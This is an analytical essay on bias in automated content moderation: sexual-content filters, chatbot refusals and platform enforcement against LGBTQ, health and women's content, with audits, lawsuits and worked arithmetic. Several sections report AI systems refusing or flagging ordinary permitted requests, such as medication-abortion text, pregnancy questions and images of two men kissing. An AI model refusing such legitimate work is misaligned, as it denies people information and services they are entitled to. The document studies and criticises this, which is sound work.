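Tranchese argues that training data shaped by sexist assumptions, standards centred on men and biased developers have produced a system that treats violence and pornography as mutually exclusive. Another, more mundane explanation is that a gun looks much the same in any picture, whereas a hand on a neck may be a caress or an assault, which is hard to tell from a small thumbnail. The two explanations are compatible, since people decided which kinds of violence were worth training the tools to recognise. Testing the tools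 on strangulation in ordinary film scenes would help to show whether they miss the act in general or only during sex.

Canada's harm test depends on telling violent sex from other explicit sex, which the tools in *What counts as harm?* can't reliably do. This matters less on a site that bans all pornography, where a filter should remove the thumbnail for its nudity anyway. On a site that allows pornography, a nudity score doesn't help, and a moderator who relies on the violence label will miss the strangulation.

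## Text filters, chatbots and refused requests

Text filters rely only on words, and some words common in pornography are also ordinary names for groups of people. Pornography sites use "lesbian" as a category, for example, and many women use it to describe themselves. A filter that doesn't distinguish the two uses will block a support group's newsletter along with the pornography.

### How an identity word becomes a sign of sex

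Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 5,000 sexual texts and 5,000 harmless ones, and "lesbian" appears in 90 of the sexual texts and 10 of the harmless ones. The simplest kind of classifier treats each word as separate evidence and updates the odds that a text is sexual:

new odds = old odds × P(word | sexual) / P(word | harmless).

For "lesbian", the last fraction is 9. If the other words in "My lesbian aunt is coming to stay" put the odds at 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%, "lesbian" raises them to 9 to 5, or 64%. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block this sentence but pass "My aunt is coming to stay".

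This can happen even if the developer isn't prejudiced. The classifier has learned its examples correctly, but they poorly represent how people use the word outside pornography. Another 80 harmless texts containing it would lower the fraction to about 1. A man writing about his wife faces much less risk, because "wife" is common in all kinds of harmless text.

Modern filters assess the whole sentence, so a single word should count for less, but the largest audit of them still found traces of the effect.

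### Five services and nine groups

Proebsting and colleagues sent about 568,000 texts through five moderation services: those of OpenAI and Google Cloud, Meta's Llama Guard, Anthropic's Claude, and Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit. They used Claude, a general model, with a short sample prompt that Anthropic had published, so its results don't describe the safeguards in Anthropic's own products.

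Most of the texts came from four older collections of online comments, tweets and forum posts. The other three collections held film plots, summaries of television episodes, and OpenAI's own test material. The researchers mostly used existing labels, lists of words that name each group, and Wikipedia's film categories to decide which group a text was about. The word lists agreed with human labels at least 93% of the time for every group.

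The table shows each group's false positive rate divided by the overall rate, for the three services that return a yes-or-no flag. The last row gives the overall rate. "Stories" stands for the three newer collections.

| Text about | OpenAI, comments | OpenAI, stories | Llama Guard, comments | Llama Guard, stories | Claude, comments | Claude, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
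| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Non-Christians | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
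| Disabled people | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Overall rate | 20% | 3% | 20% | 6% | 60% | 8% |

Proebsting and colleagues conclude that, except for straight people and Christians, the services wrongly suppress text about every group more than other text. But in their table, all three services flagged harmless comments about disabled people less often than average, and OpenAI's service flagged text about Christians more often than average. Only men and non-Christians score above 1 in every column.

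The highest figure, 5.05, is for men and comes from 72 wrongly flagged texts out of roughly 450. The researchers also ran a regression on all the texts to estimate how much each group's label raises the odds of a wrong flag, holding the other labels and text length constant. By this estimate, the label for women raises the odds more than the label for men on all three services.

In the same regression, an LGBT label raised the odds of a wrong flag by about two thirds on OpenAI's service and doubled them on Llama Guard, while a straight label made no detectable difference on either. With Claude, the LGBT label had no detectable effect, but the straight label cut the odds by about 40%. All three were therefore more lenient toward text about straight people than text about LGBT people.

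Google's service and Perspective return scores, so for these two the audit compared each group's median score with the overall median. Perspective did best, with a worst ratio of 1.58, for comments about LGBT people. Google's worst ratio was 3.58, for stories about non-Christians, but this is weak evidence of bias. The audit took each text's highest score in any category, and Google's categories include "religion and belief", where a film about a rabbi should score highly.

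OpenAI's service returns scores as well as flags. The median score for LGBT stories was only a quarter of the overall median, yet the service flagged them 1.64 times as often. Most of the summaries must have scored as very safe while a minority crossed the threshold, so an auditor who looked only at median scores would have missed the problem.

### Which mistakes were about sex

Three of the services report results by category. All three were more likely to wrongly flag text as sexual when it was about LGBT people or straight people than when it was about other subjects. Text about disabled people was flagged for self-harm, and text about non-Christians was flagged for hate.

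A simple explanation for the shared result for gay and straight text is that people mostly mention sexual orientation when writing about relationships. One of the older collections helps separate the effect of the words from that of the subject, because it puts different identity words into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". After OpenAI trained its filter on phrases like these, its wrong flags fell to zero or nearly zero for most groups. The ratio was still 3.59 for LGBT words and 1.83 for straight words.

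Even the larger ratio represents few mistakes, since the filter wrongly flagged 79 of about 7,400 harmless phrases with LGBT words, or roughly 1%. Someone who writes one such sentence will probably never notice, but a person running a gay advice service with thousands of messages a day will see these errors constantly. Llama Guard and Claude flagged these phrases slightly less often than average, so the association isn't inevitable.

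Sexual content also caused few of the wrong flags on comments. The researchers read 50 of each service's mistakes in each kind of text. Of OpenAI's 50 mistaken flags on comments, 42 were on political texts and three on sexual ones. Of its 50 on stories, 25 were on sexual texts and 29 on violent ones (some were both). Claude's mistakes included a passage about a law that punished eunuchs for appearing in public dressed as women. A filter that blocks such a passage makes it harder to write about the persecution of people who didn't conform to gender norms.

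Some of the filters' apparent mistakes may be correct decisions, because the labels on most of the comments record whether a text is toxic or hateful, not whether it is sexual. One tweet counted as harmless in the audit is a crude joke about oral sex, which a sexual content filter should flag. The stories have better labels for this purpose, since a summary of a film suitable for 13-year-olds is very unlikely to be pornographic. But films about different groups also have different plots, as Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge.

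The audit therefore gives good evidence that naming a group, including some majority groups, can raise the risk of a wrong flag. It gives much weaker evidence that minorities always fare worse. In the comments, the minority in each pair usually fared worse, except for race. In the stories, race showed no consistent pattern, and OpenAI's service flagged stories about straight people slightly more often than stories about LGBT people. The category "LGBT" also combines a gay man's wedding with a trans woman's surgery, so the overall rate could conceal a high rate for one and a low rate for the other.

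### Questions about health

A chatbot can refuse a request that no filter has flagged, because its makers have trained it to decline some requests. Users usually can't tell whether the chatbot or a filter blocked a request.

Refusals about health probably matter most. The Intercept (2023) published an account by a writer who asked two image generators for "pills used in medication abortion" in the style of Matisse. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 displayed a message that the request might break its content policy, and Midjourney displayed one that the word "abortion" was banned. Midjourney was evidently using a blocklist, with the same faults as the blocklists schools used twenty years earlier.

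Chatbots in 2026 rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 questions in each of nine languages to four models and counted outright refusals that gave no substantive information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini-3-Flash never. Of GPT-4o's 3,600 answers, about 16 were refusals, and 14 of those were in Swahili or Zulu. It refused one in every 50 questions in Zulu and almost none in English.

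These questions covered medicine in general, and a model that answers questions about kidneys might still refuse questions about anal sex. No published test seems to give refusal rates for current chatbots on sexual health alone, or to compare responses to gay and straight versions of the same question, though such a study would be easy to run.

Separate safety filters are less reliable than the chatbots. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested three safety models on 56 clinician-reviewed questions about pregnancy and the period after birth. The models flagged them inconsistently, and one classed "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. The problem is the same as with "lesbian", since "kicking" usually refers to violence in text but almost never does in an antenatal clinic.

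Refusals can also change without notice, so a single test can be out of date within weeks. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that asks chatbots every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal and flagging rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5's were lower than GPT-4.1's on almost every topic. In early September 2025, however, GPT-5 began to refuse to repeat text about medication abortion. Texas legislators had just passed a bill that let people sue anyone who mailed abortion pills. The timing suggests a link, but nothing shows that the bill caused the change.

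A refusal does more harm when the user has nobody else to ask. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health, and sexual or gender health. Some of the 60 LGBTQ+ participants thought a chatbot might be less biased against them than the people they knew. But the LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used one in a given situation, a rough estimate because there were only 13 others. Their reasons included privacy and chatbots' tendency to flatter users, so most of them may be staying away for reasons other than refusals.

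### Therapy transcripts

Therapists and their clients talk about sex, abuse and suicide, so filters might be expected to interrupt them often. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, tested this on transcripts of 258 counselling sessions, 154 of them good examples and 104 poor ones. They ran each transcript five times through three moderation models and took the majority result. Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts using OpenAI's categories to decide what a filter should flag.

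OpenAI's model flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but would have flagged only about 3% without its "specialized advice" category, which covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Over-blocking in this test therefore came mainly from applying a rule against giving advice to people whose job is to advise, and had very little to do with sex.

The filters missed harmful counselling responses more often than they flagged harmless items. OpenAI's model caught only 9% of the harmful responses, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of this catch rate and the share of harmless items that pass. Together, these figures imply that OpenAI's model wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless items, ShieldGemma almost none and Llama Guard about 33%.

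Those rates are inconsistent with the overall ones. A filter that flags 34% of harmful items and 33% of harmless ones must flag at least 33% of everything, but the paper gives 28%. The researchers may have counted whole conversations in one place and single remarks in the other. Either way, Llama Guard was hardly better than chance at distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones. The study tested filters, not chatbots, and has no separate results for sexual topics or for gay clients.

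### Two men kissing

The fairest test of a romance filter would use pairs of prompts that differ only in the sex of one character. The closest example is an undated complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Gender-Based Filtering in Image Generation*. The anonymous poster asked ChatGPT for pictures of couples hugging and kissing, with the same poses and clothes each time. The poster reported that ChatGPT readily showed a man and a woman doing both, and showed two women hugging and usually kissing, but repeatedly blocked or distorted the scene when the couple was two men.

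That is the double standard of the 1950s, when Eric Julber wouldn't let *ONE*'s male characters hold hands and thought officials were easier on lesbians. But the complaint includes no counts, and image filters are so erratic that a few refusals in a row could happen by chance. If a filter refuses 2% of straight prompts and 6% of gay ones, a researcher needs nearly 400 prompts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No one appears to have published such a test of a current model.

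Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) counted rejected prompts in *Un-Straightening Generative AI* but had no comparison group. In early 2024 they gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts, or 19%. One artist entered the word "intimacy" 24 times. DALL-E 3 rejected it five times, and none of the 19 pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. GPT-4 also wrote love poems for this artist, who found them so coy that he compared them to the work of a closeted poet from a century ago. It refused to make them more explicit.

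The 19% is weak evidence of how DALL-E 3 treated gay people in particular, because many of the artists were trying to break the system, and straight artists with the same aim might have had as many refusals. The words most closely tied to rejection included "erotic", but also "police", "cop" and "acab", an anti-police slogan. Two artists did notice that pictures of women were harder to get, which fits the results for image classifiers. Both models are now old, and OpenAI has since relaxed its written rules for sexual content in fiction.

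Leaving out same-sex couples is a separate problem from refusing requests. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) had a model continue a story about a nurse's wedding. The model nearly always named the nurse Sarah and the partner Marcus. When the text said "his partner", the nurse became a man, but he still married a woman in most continuations. *Exclusive Flux* reports a bias against LGBTQ+ couples in images generated by Flux. No filter blocked anything in these cases, so false positive rates don't measure them, and users are less likely to notice them than a refusal.

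### Prompts that name a group

Chatbots refuse abusive requests about some groups more often than about others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for abusive requests, such as a request for an essay on why a group deserves no education, and filled in each with 41 groups. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama and Gemini refused most often when the targets were trans men and trans women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. All three refused least often when the targets were heterosexuals.

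Refusing these requests is correct, so the study shows under-blocking for heterosexuals and good protection for trans people. But a model that has learned to be careful around the word "transgender" may also refuse harmless requests that contain it, which Khorramrouz and Levy didn't test. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) offers some reassurance. It asked models how society views various groups and found that refusals depended more on how the question was asked than on which group it named.

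Image generators can refuse requests because they name a racial or religious group. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests overall, 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion. It refused all three times when asked to draw "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". The prompt contained nothing sexual, and Google's system presumably refused it to avoid stereotypes. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture only 18 times, or for 0.3% of requests.

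The refusal rates of two generators from the same year differed by 21 percentage points, which suggests that refusals on this scale are a company's choice rather than a limit of the technology. The published refusal rates don't cover trans people or same-sex couples.

The evidence on how these filters affect trans people is mostly testimony. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical filter for "sexually explicit" images. They argued that such filters remove drag performers and trans creators regardless of context, and asked who had defined the term. That is a good question, but they didn't measure anything. They drew on earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Ungless and colleagues that is too old to establish what generators do in 2026.

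A plain request for a portrait of a trans woman could fail because the generator sexualises the picture and the output filter then blocks it, as happened with the portraits of women that Doh and colleagues generated. Dinkar and colleagues' raters saw a tendency to sexualise in pictures of non-binary people. An audit of the filter alone would find no mistake, because the blocked picture would be sexualised.

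### When the rule is about hate

A rule against hate speech can silence the people it is meant to protect. Canada's harm test had a similar effect. Feminists had defended it as protection for women, but it led to a shop's conviction for selling a lesbian magazine. Many gay and Black people use slurs for their own group as terms of pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and the older Perspective tool on 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word. Members of the communities these words target had judged whether each use was reclaimed or hostile.

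No system agreed with them reliably. Overall agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a safety model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of all three words. The test is slightly unfair to WildGuard, because its makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not free-standing posts, but a platform that used it on posts would get that result.

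Telling the filter about reclaimed language only partly helps it distinguish reclaimed uses from hostile ones. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average estimate of the probability that a post broke the rule fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones. Its score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because it became more lenient overall.

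The communities don't agree among themselves either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the judgements for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 people recruited through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word. Some of the disagreement comes from the task, since a post on its own rarely shows who wrote it or to whom. The annotators had to assume that the author of each post belonged to the group. A filter usually doesn't have that information, and a platform that asked users to prove it would be collecting records of who is gay.

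## Enforcement and appeal on platforms

After a classifier scores a post, the platform's procedures and other users determine what happens to it. Suppose a platform deletes anything that scores above 0.9 for nudity, sends scores from 0.7 to 0.9 to a human reviewer, and shows posts that score from 0.4 to 0.7 to fewer people. A gay bar posts a photograph of a shirtless dancer that scores 0.65, so the picture stays up with a smaller audience. If someone reports it, a reviewer looks at it despite its score and may delete it. A deletion usually counts against the account, and several can lead to suspension. The bar may not think of appealing until its account is suspended.

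### Downranking and penalties

Downranking can disadvantage a group even if none of its posts crosses a threshold. A platform might multiply a post's value in a viewer's feed by one minus its sexual score. A photograph of a woman that scores 0.4 then keeps 60% of its value, and a matching photograph of a man that scores 0.1 keeps 90%. Someone who scrolls through the top 50 of 500 posts may see the man's photograph but not the woman's. A false positive rate would not measure this, because it counts only the posts that a filter flags.

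Thach, Mayworm and colleagues point out in *(In)visible moderation* (2022) that the workings of moderation are largely invisible even when a platform removes content, and downranking is even harder to detect. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues quote a trans and disability advocate whose Instagram posts no longer appeared under the hashtags that had brought in trans and disabled readers. The advocate blamed shadowbanning, which is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it.

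Account penalties turn small differences in error rates into large ones. Imagine that a platform suspends any account with five strikes in a year, and that two people each post 200 harmless pictures. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of one person's pictures, that person has about a 5% chance of suspension. If it removes 4% of the other's, the chance is about 90%. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody gets a strike cancelled on appeal.)

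### Whose complaints count

User reports, like the complaint that began Marvin Miller's case, depend on what offends the person who complains. Haimson and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warn that the norms behind such reports may be sexist or homophobic.

An organised group may be able to get a harmless post removed just by reporting it often enough. If each report leads to a fresh review, and reviewers misjudge the post 3% of the time, twenty reports carry a risk of

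1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

A platform can largely prevent this by merging repeated reports of the same post. People who report mainly one group are harder to deal with. Suppose two groups each publish 100 pictures that break a nudity rule, and campaigners report 80 of group A's and five of group B's. Reviewers who apply the rule perfectly remove all 85. The false positive rate is zero for both groups, yet the campaigners' taste has become the standard in practice, because the rule is enforced almost entirely against A. An auditor would notice only by comparing the false negative rates, which are 20% for A and 95% for B.

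It is hard to say how common mass-reporting campaigns are. In one of Haimson and colleagues' surveys, only a handful of 207 people who had lost posts or accounts described mass reporting, but users may never learn of a campaign against them. Of those who had lost a post, 68% thought the platform had removed it and about 23% blamed another user acting as a moderator.

### Tumblr and New York City

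Tumblr's December 2018 ban on adult content covered photographs and videos of "real-life human genitals", but Fortune (2018) reported that written erotica could stay, as could nudity in sculpture and illustrations if it showed no sex act. Some users were already worried about what would happen to LGBTQ erotic art. Tumblr then enforced the ban with a filter that flagged even the company's own examples of acceptable posts, according to EFF's *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*.

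New York City's Commission on Human Rights began investigating that month, after reports that the ban would affect LGBTQ users more than others. It settled with Tumblr in January 2022 without filing a formal complaint. Under the terms Robertson reports in *Tumblr is settling with NYC's human rights agency*, Tumblr had 180 days to hire an expert on sexual orientation and gender identity and to train its moderators. It also had to revise its appeals process and hire someone who understood image classification to check whether its algorithms were more likely to flag LGBTQ content. It agreed to re-examine 3,000 old cases in which users had won their appeals, looking for signs of bias.

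The Commission alleged that the ban had fallen disproportionately on LGBTQ users but gave no details of its evidence. The city's law doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate, so an unequal effect could have been enough. If the case had gone to court, Tumblr could have relied on the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what they publish or remove. The settlement therefore shows that a regulator took the allegation seriously and that Tumblr preferred to cooperate, but not how often the filter misjudged gay users' posts.

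Automattic, which bought Tumblr from Verizon in 2019, had already added more human oversight. Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* reports that Automattic also replaced the classifier and had people make the final decision on appeals. It adds that Tumblr had apologised before the ban because its Safe Mode had hidden LGBTQ posts that weren't explicit.

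The 3,000 old cases are useful for finding patterns, such as a run of wrongly removed pictures of scars from chest surgery. But they leave out people who never appealed or who appealed and lost. They also leave out the harmless posts that the filter passed, so an expert couldn't calculate a false positive rate from them.

Later in 2022 Tumblr began to allow nudity again, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Tumblr says clothing is optional again*. That probably helped users with harmless nude pictures more than a better classifier would have, because it removed the rule that a filter could misapply.

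### YouTube's Restricted Mode

Restricted Mode is an optional YouTube setting that hides videos with mature themes, including sex, drug use and war. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2020) explains that either an algorithm or a user can classify a video as unsuitable, and that YouTube's staff review the decision if the creator appeals.

In August 2019 a group of LGBTQ creators sued Google and YouTube. They alleged that YouTube had hidden some of their videos in Restricted Mode, put age limits on others and stopped advertisements from running on some, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators*.

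Judge Virginia DeMarchi rejected every claim over the next four years. YouTube is not part of the state, so it could not have violated the creators' First Amendment rights. Law Street Media's *Court Stands by Dismissal Ruling in Favor of Google and YouTube* reports that Section 230 defeated the creators' claims under California's discrimination and unfair competition laws. The creators also accused YouTube of false advertising, but an appeals court had recently held that YouTube's statements about moderation are not advertising, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains.

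The creators' remaining claim was that YouTube had broken its contract with them by acting in bad faith. Goldman (2023), in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*, describes how it failed. The creators conceded that YouTube had broad discretion to remove or restrict videos. Their best argument was that YouTube promised to apply its guidelines "to everyone equally", but the company had apparently added those words in 2021, two years after they sued.

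The appeals court's decision on advertising came from a suit by Prager University, a conservative group that objected to YouTube restricting several dozen of its videos. Creators with very different politics had made much the same complaint and lost for some of the same reasons. A suit over alleged racial bias also failed. According to MediaPost's *YouTube Prevails In Battle With Content Creators Who Alleged Discrimination*, its plaintiffs alleged that a Google employee had admitted in 2017 that the algorithm discriminated against LGBTQ and Black users, among others.

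To rule on the motion to dismiss, DeMarchi assumed the allegations were true and concluded that the law still offered no remedy. She therefore never decided whether Restricted Mode was biased, and the case ended without anyone comparing, for example, how often YouTube restricted videos of gay and straight weddings.

### Accounts that vanish from Instagram

According to Wells (2026), in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*, more than 50 organisations working on queer rights, abortion and reproductive health accused Meta in December 2025 of removing or restricting accounts on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta denied targeting them and said everyone on its platforms is "subject to the same set of rules" (Bond and Savin, 2025). The Ninth Circuit gave *ONE* a similar answer in 1957. Meta's reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can apply the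 same rules to everyone and still make more mistakes with some groups.

The suspensions continued in 2026. Marty Sokol, a Los Angeles club owner, found his venue's Instagram page gone on New Year's Day, and by June Meta had also suspended the accounts of about a dozen of his staff and promoters. In May, at least five prominent queer accounts in Brazil with a combined 1.7 million followers disappeared. The same month, a coalition of European publications and venues sent Meta a formal legal demand. Catch One, which opened as a nightclub for Black lesbians, couldn't promote itself as usual on Facebook and Instagram, and its owner estimated that ticket sales fell by as much as 80%.

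Sexual content rules may not explain all of these cases. Meta reportedly flagged the Stud, a San Francisco bar, for content about human trafficking. Pinsof and York (2026), in *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, write that just talking about prescription medication or abortion care can trigger a removal, which sounds more like a rule about selling drugs. Owners often don't know which rule was applied. The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the nightclub Anthem Orlando two days after the city's Pride weekend in October 2026, in a notice that named no post or policy. The owner appealed the same day and had heard nothing when he wrote about it publicly. Meta also suspended a replacement account, which had a zero in place of the "o".

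Publicity often worked better than an appeal, but users with few followers can't count on getting it. The pages of Sokol's clubs returned after the *Los Angeles Times* contacted Meta, and Catch One's Facebook page returned after a state politician contacted the company. The Advocate titled its 2026 article *Meta had to be shamed into restoring queer club pages*. Jimenez Larios (2026) reports in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta's moderation machine* that some San Francisco pages came back within a day, some only after a public outcry and some never.

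In November the media advocacy group GLAAD and two other organisations began a campaign urging Meta to stop suspending LGBTQ accounts, restore those wrongly penalised and adopt more transparent safeguards, according to The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026). Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reports that one of them, Repro Uncensored, counted more than fifty suspended LGBTQ accounts in one week.

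The number of accounts Meta restored is fairly good evidence that it suspended many of them by mistake, but much weaker evidence that such mistakes fall mainly on LGBTQ people. Nobody outside Meta knows how many other nightclubs lost their accounts in the same months, and no advocacy group counts suspensions of straight clubs. Meta could answer the question by publishing the figures.

### What users say they lost

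To compare groups directly, Haimson and colleagues asked 909 American adults whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down one of their posts or accounts for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers recruited extra trans people, LGBTQ people, ethnic minorities and conservatives so that each group would be large enough to study.

Among trans participants, 46% had lost a post, compared with 26% of cisgender participants (people who are neither trans nor non-binary). Among conservatives, 34% had, compared with 25% of moderates. Trans people were also more likely to have lost an account, as were conservatives (21%, compared with 10% of moderates) and Black participants (16%, compared with 10% of white participants). Gay, lesbian and bisexual people who weren't trans did not report significantly more removals than others, which counts against the expectation that today's platforms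 would repeat the 1950s.

A second survey asked people what sites had removed. The researchers analysed 207 answers from conservative, trans and Black participants and compared them with the sites' rules. The table shows how many people in each group described each kind of removal.

| What the site removed | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts treated as adult that followed the rules | 2 | 14 | 8 |
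| Adult posts that broke the rules | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Clearly false information | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Trans and conservative participants described very different removals. One trans participant said Tumblr had removed a selfie of them with their chest taped flat, although its rules allowed the picture, and another said it had flagged videos of their cats as sexual. A conservative participant said Instagram had removed a picture with "a little boob action", which was against its rules.

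Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservative participants mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while trans and Black participants mostly lost posts that followed them or fell into a grey area. For sexual content, this holds for trans participants but not for Black participants. More Black participants described losing adult posts that broke the rules than adult posts that followed them. Twenty participants were both Black and conservative, so the groups overlap.

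The researchers never saw the posts and relied on short descriptions from people who all thought the removal was wrong. Someone who has broken a rule may describe the post favorably. The researchers also acknowledge that they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they judged borderline answers. These limitations don't make their main contrast unlikely, because several conservatives described plain violations in their own words.

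### Why surveys can't measure bias

The survey counted people who had lost at least one post, not the share of posts that sites removed, so people who post more are more likely to be counted. If a site removes 2% of everyone's posts, someone who posts 15 times has a 26% chance of losing at least one, and someone who posts 30 times has a 45% chance. Those figures nearly match the gap between cisgender and trans participants, even though the site in this example treats every post alike. Nothing suggests that trans people post twice as often, but the survey can't rule it out. It also left out people who accepted a removal, so a group that is quicker to object will appear to have more posts removed.

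DSA Observatory (2023) nevertheless cites the survey as part of the "clear evidence" that over-removal harms marginalised groups disproportionately, which is too strong a description. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) describes a follow-up study of public comments on the Oversight Board's nudity case. Such comments can help explain how moderation goes wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because the people who write to the Board are self-selected.

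A proper test would start with a random sample of all posts, including those the platform left up. For each post, researchers would need the filter's score, any user reports, the reviewer's decision, the post's reach and the result of any appeal. Independent annotators would label the posts without knowing what the platform had done. Researchers would also need to know which groups users belonged to. They could ask volunteers to link a confidential survey to their accounts, since guessing from photographs would misclassify the people whose treatment is in question.

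Companies can do some testing for racial bias themselves. Haimson and colleagues cite a report that Facebook's researchers tested a proposed moderation system for Instagram in 2019 and found that Black users were 50% more likely than white users to have their accounts automatically disabled. According to that report, managers halted the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

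### European disclosures and appeal figures

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more information about moderation. A company must normally tell users why it removed or demoted a post or suspended an account, and whether it used automated tools to decide. Online platforms, except the smallest, must send these explanations to a public database. They must also publish how many complaints they receive, how often they reverse a decision, and an estimate of how often their automated tools make mistakes.

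The database can show how many posts a company restricts as sexual and how many of those decisions were automated. But platforms must remove personal data before they submit the statements, so the entries can't show whether the person affected was gay, trans or a woman. The database also omits posts the company didn't restrict. Another part of the Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks that include discrimination, which is a more promising way to compare groups.

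Reversal rates on appeal are easy to misread, even when a company publishes them separately for nudity. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 200 of each group's removals are mistakes. Half the wronged users in group A appeal, but only a tenth of those in group B do, perhaps because they fear drawing attention to themselves. If every appeal succeeds, A gets 100 posts back and B gets 20. A reader who sees only the restored posts would think the platform had wronged A five times as often, even though it made the same number of mistakes with each group.

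A low reversal rate for nudity decisions doesn't prove that a filter is fair, because reviewers may be applying the same unequal rule, such as Meta's ban on female nipples.

### Platforms and obscenity courts

A defendant in an American obscenity trial knows which book or film the charge concerns and can argue before a judge who doesn't work for the prosecutor. Anthem Orlando's owner had neither protection. His position was closer to that of filmmakers when state censors could ban a film before it opened. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court promptly and prove that the law does not protect it. Instagram suspends an account first, and the owner then has to ask for the suspension to be reversed.

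Courts did not reliably decide obscenity cases quickly or explain their rulings. The magazine *ONE* waited more than three years for a ruling that gave almost no reasons, while some San Francisco bars got their Instagram pages back within a day. A platform could not moderate at all if it had to hold a trial over every upload.

Platform enforcement tends to leave less of a public record than court cases do. Historians can still argue about selective enforcement because cases such as those of *ONE* and Little Sister's left detailed records. A suspended Instagram page may leave only a message that it isn't available. The Oversight Board publishes reasoned decisions, but it hears very few cases.

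American courts won't use the First Amendment to force private platforms to adopt these safeguards, and the amendment gives platforms some protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a company engages in protected expression when it chooses and arranges posts for a feed under its own rules. A state law that made Instagram carry drag performers' photographs would probably meet the same objection. The European approach avoids much of this conflict because it mostly leaves the choice of rules to the company and regulates how the company explains and reviews its decisions.

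## Ways to reduce unequal blocking and what they cost

A company can reduce unequal blocking by changing a filter's threshold, training data or written rule, or the people who check it. Most of these changes let more explicit images through, cost more money or require more personal data.

### Raising the threshold

The easiest remedy is to raise the score at which a filter acts. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives a million uploads, of which 1% are explicit. Half of the harmless uploads show women and the other half show men.

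| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless images of women flagged | 39,600 (8%) | 14,850 (3%) |
| Harmless images of men flagged | 9,900 (2%) | 4,950 (1%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 6 points | 2 points |
| Ratio of the two rates | 4 | 3 |
| Explicit images missed | 500 (5%) | 1,200 (12%) |

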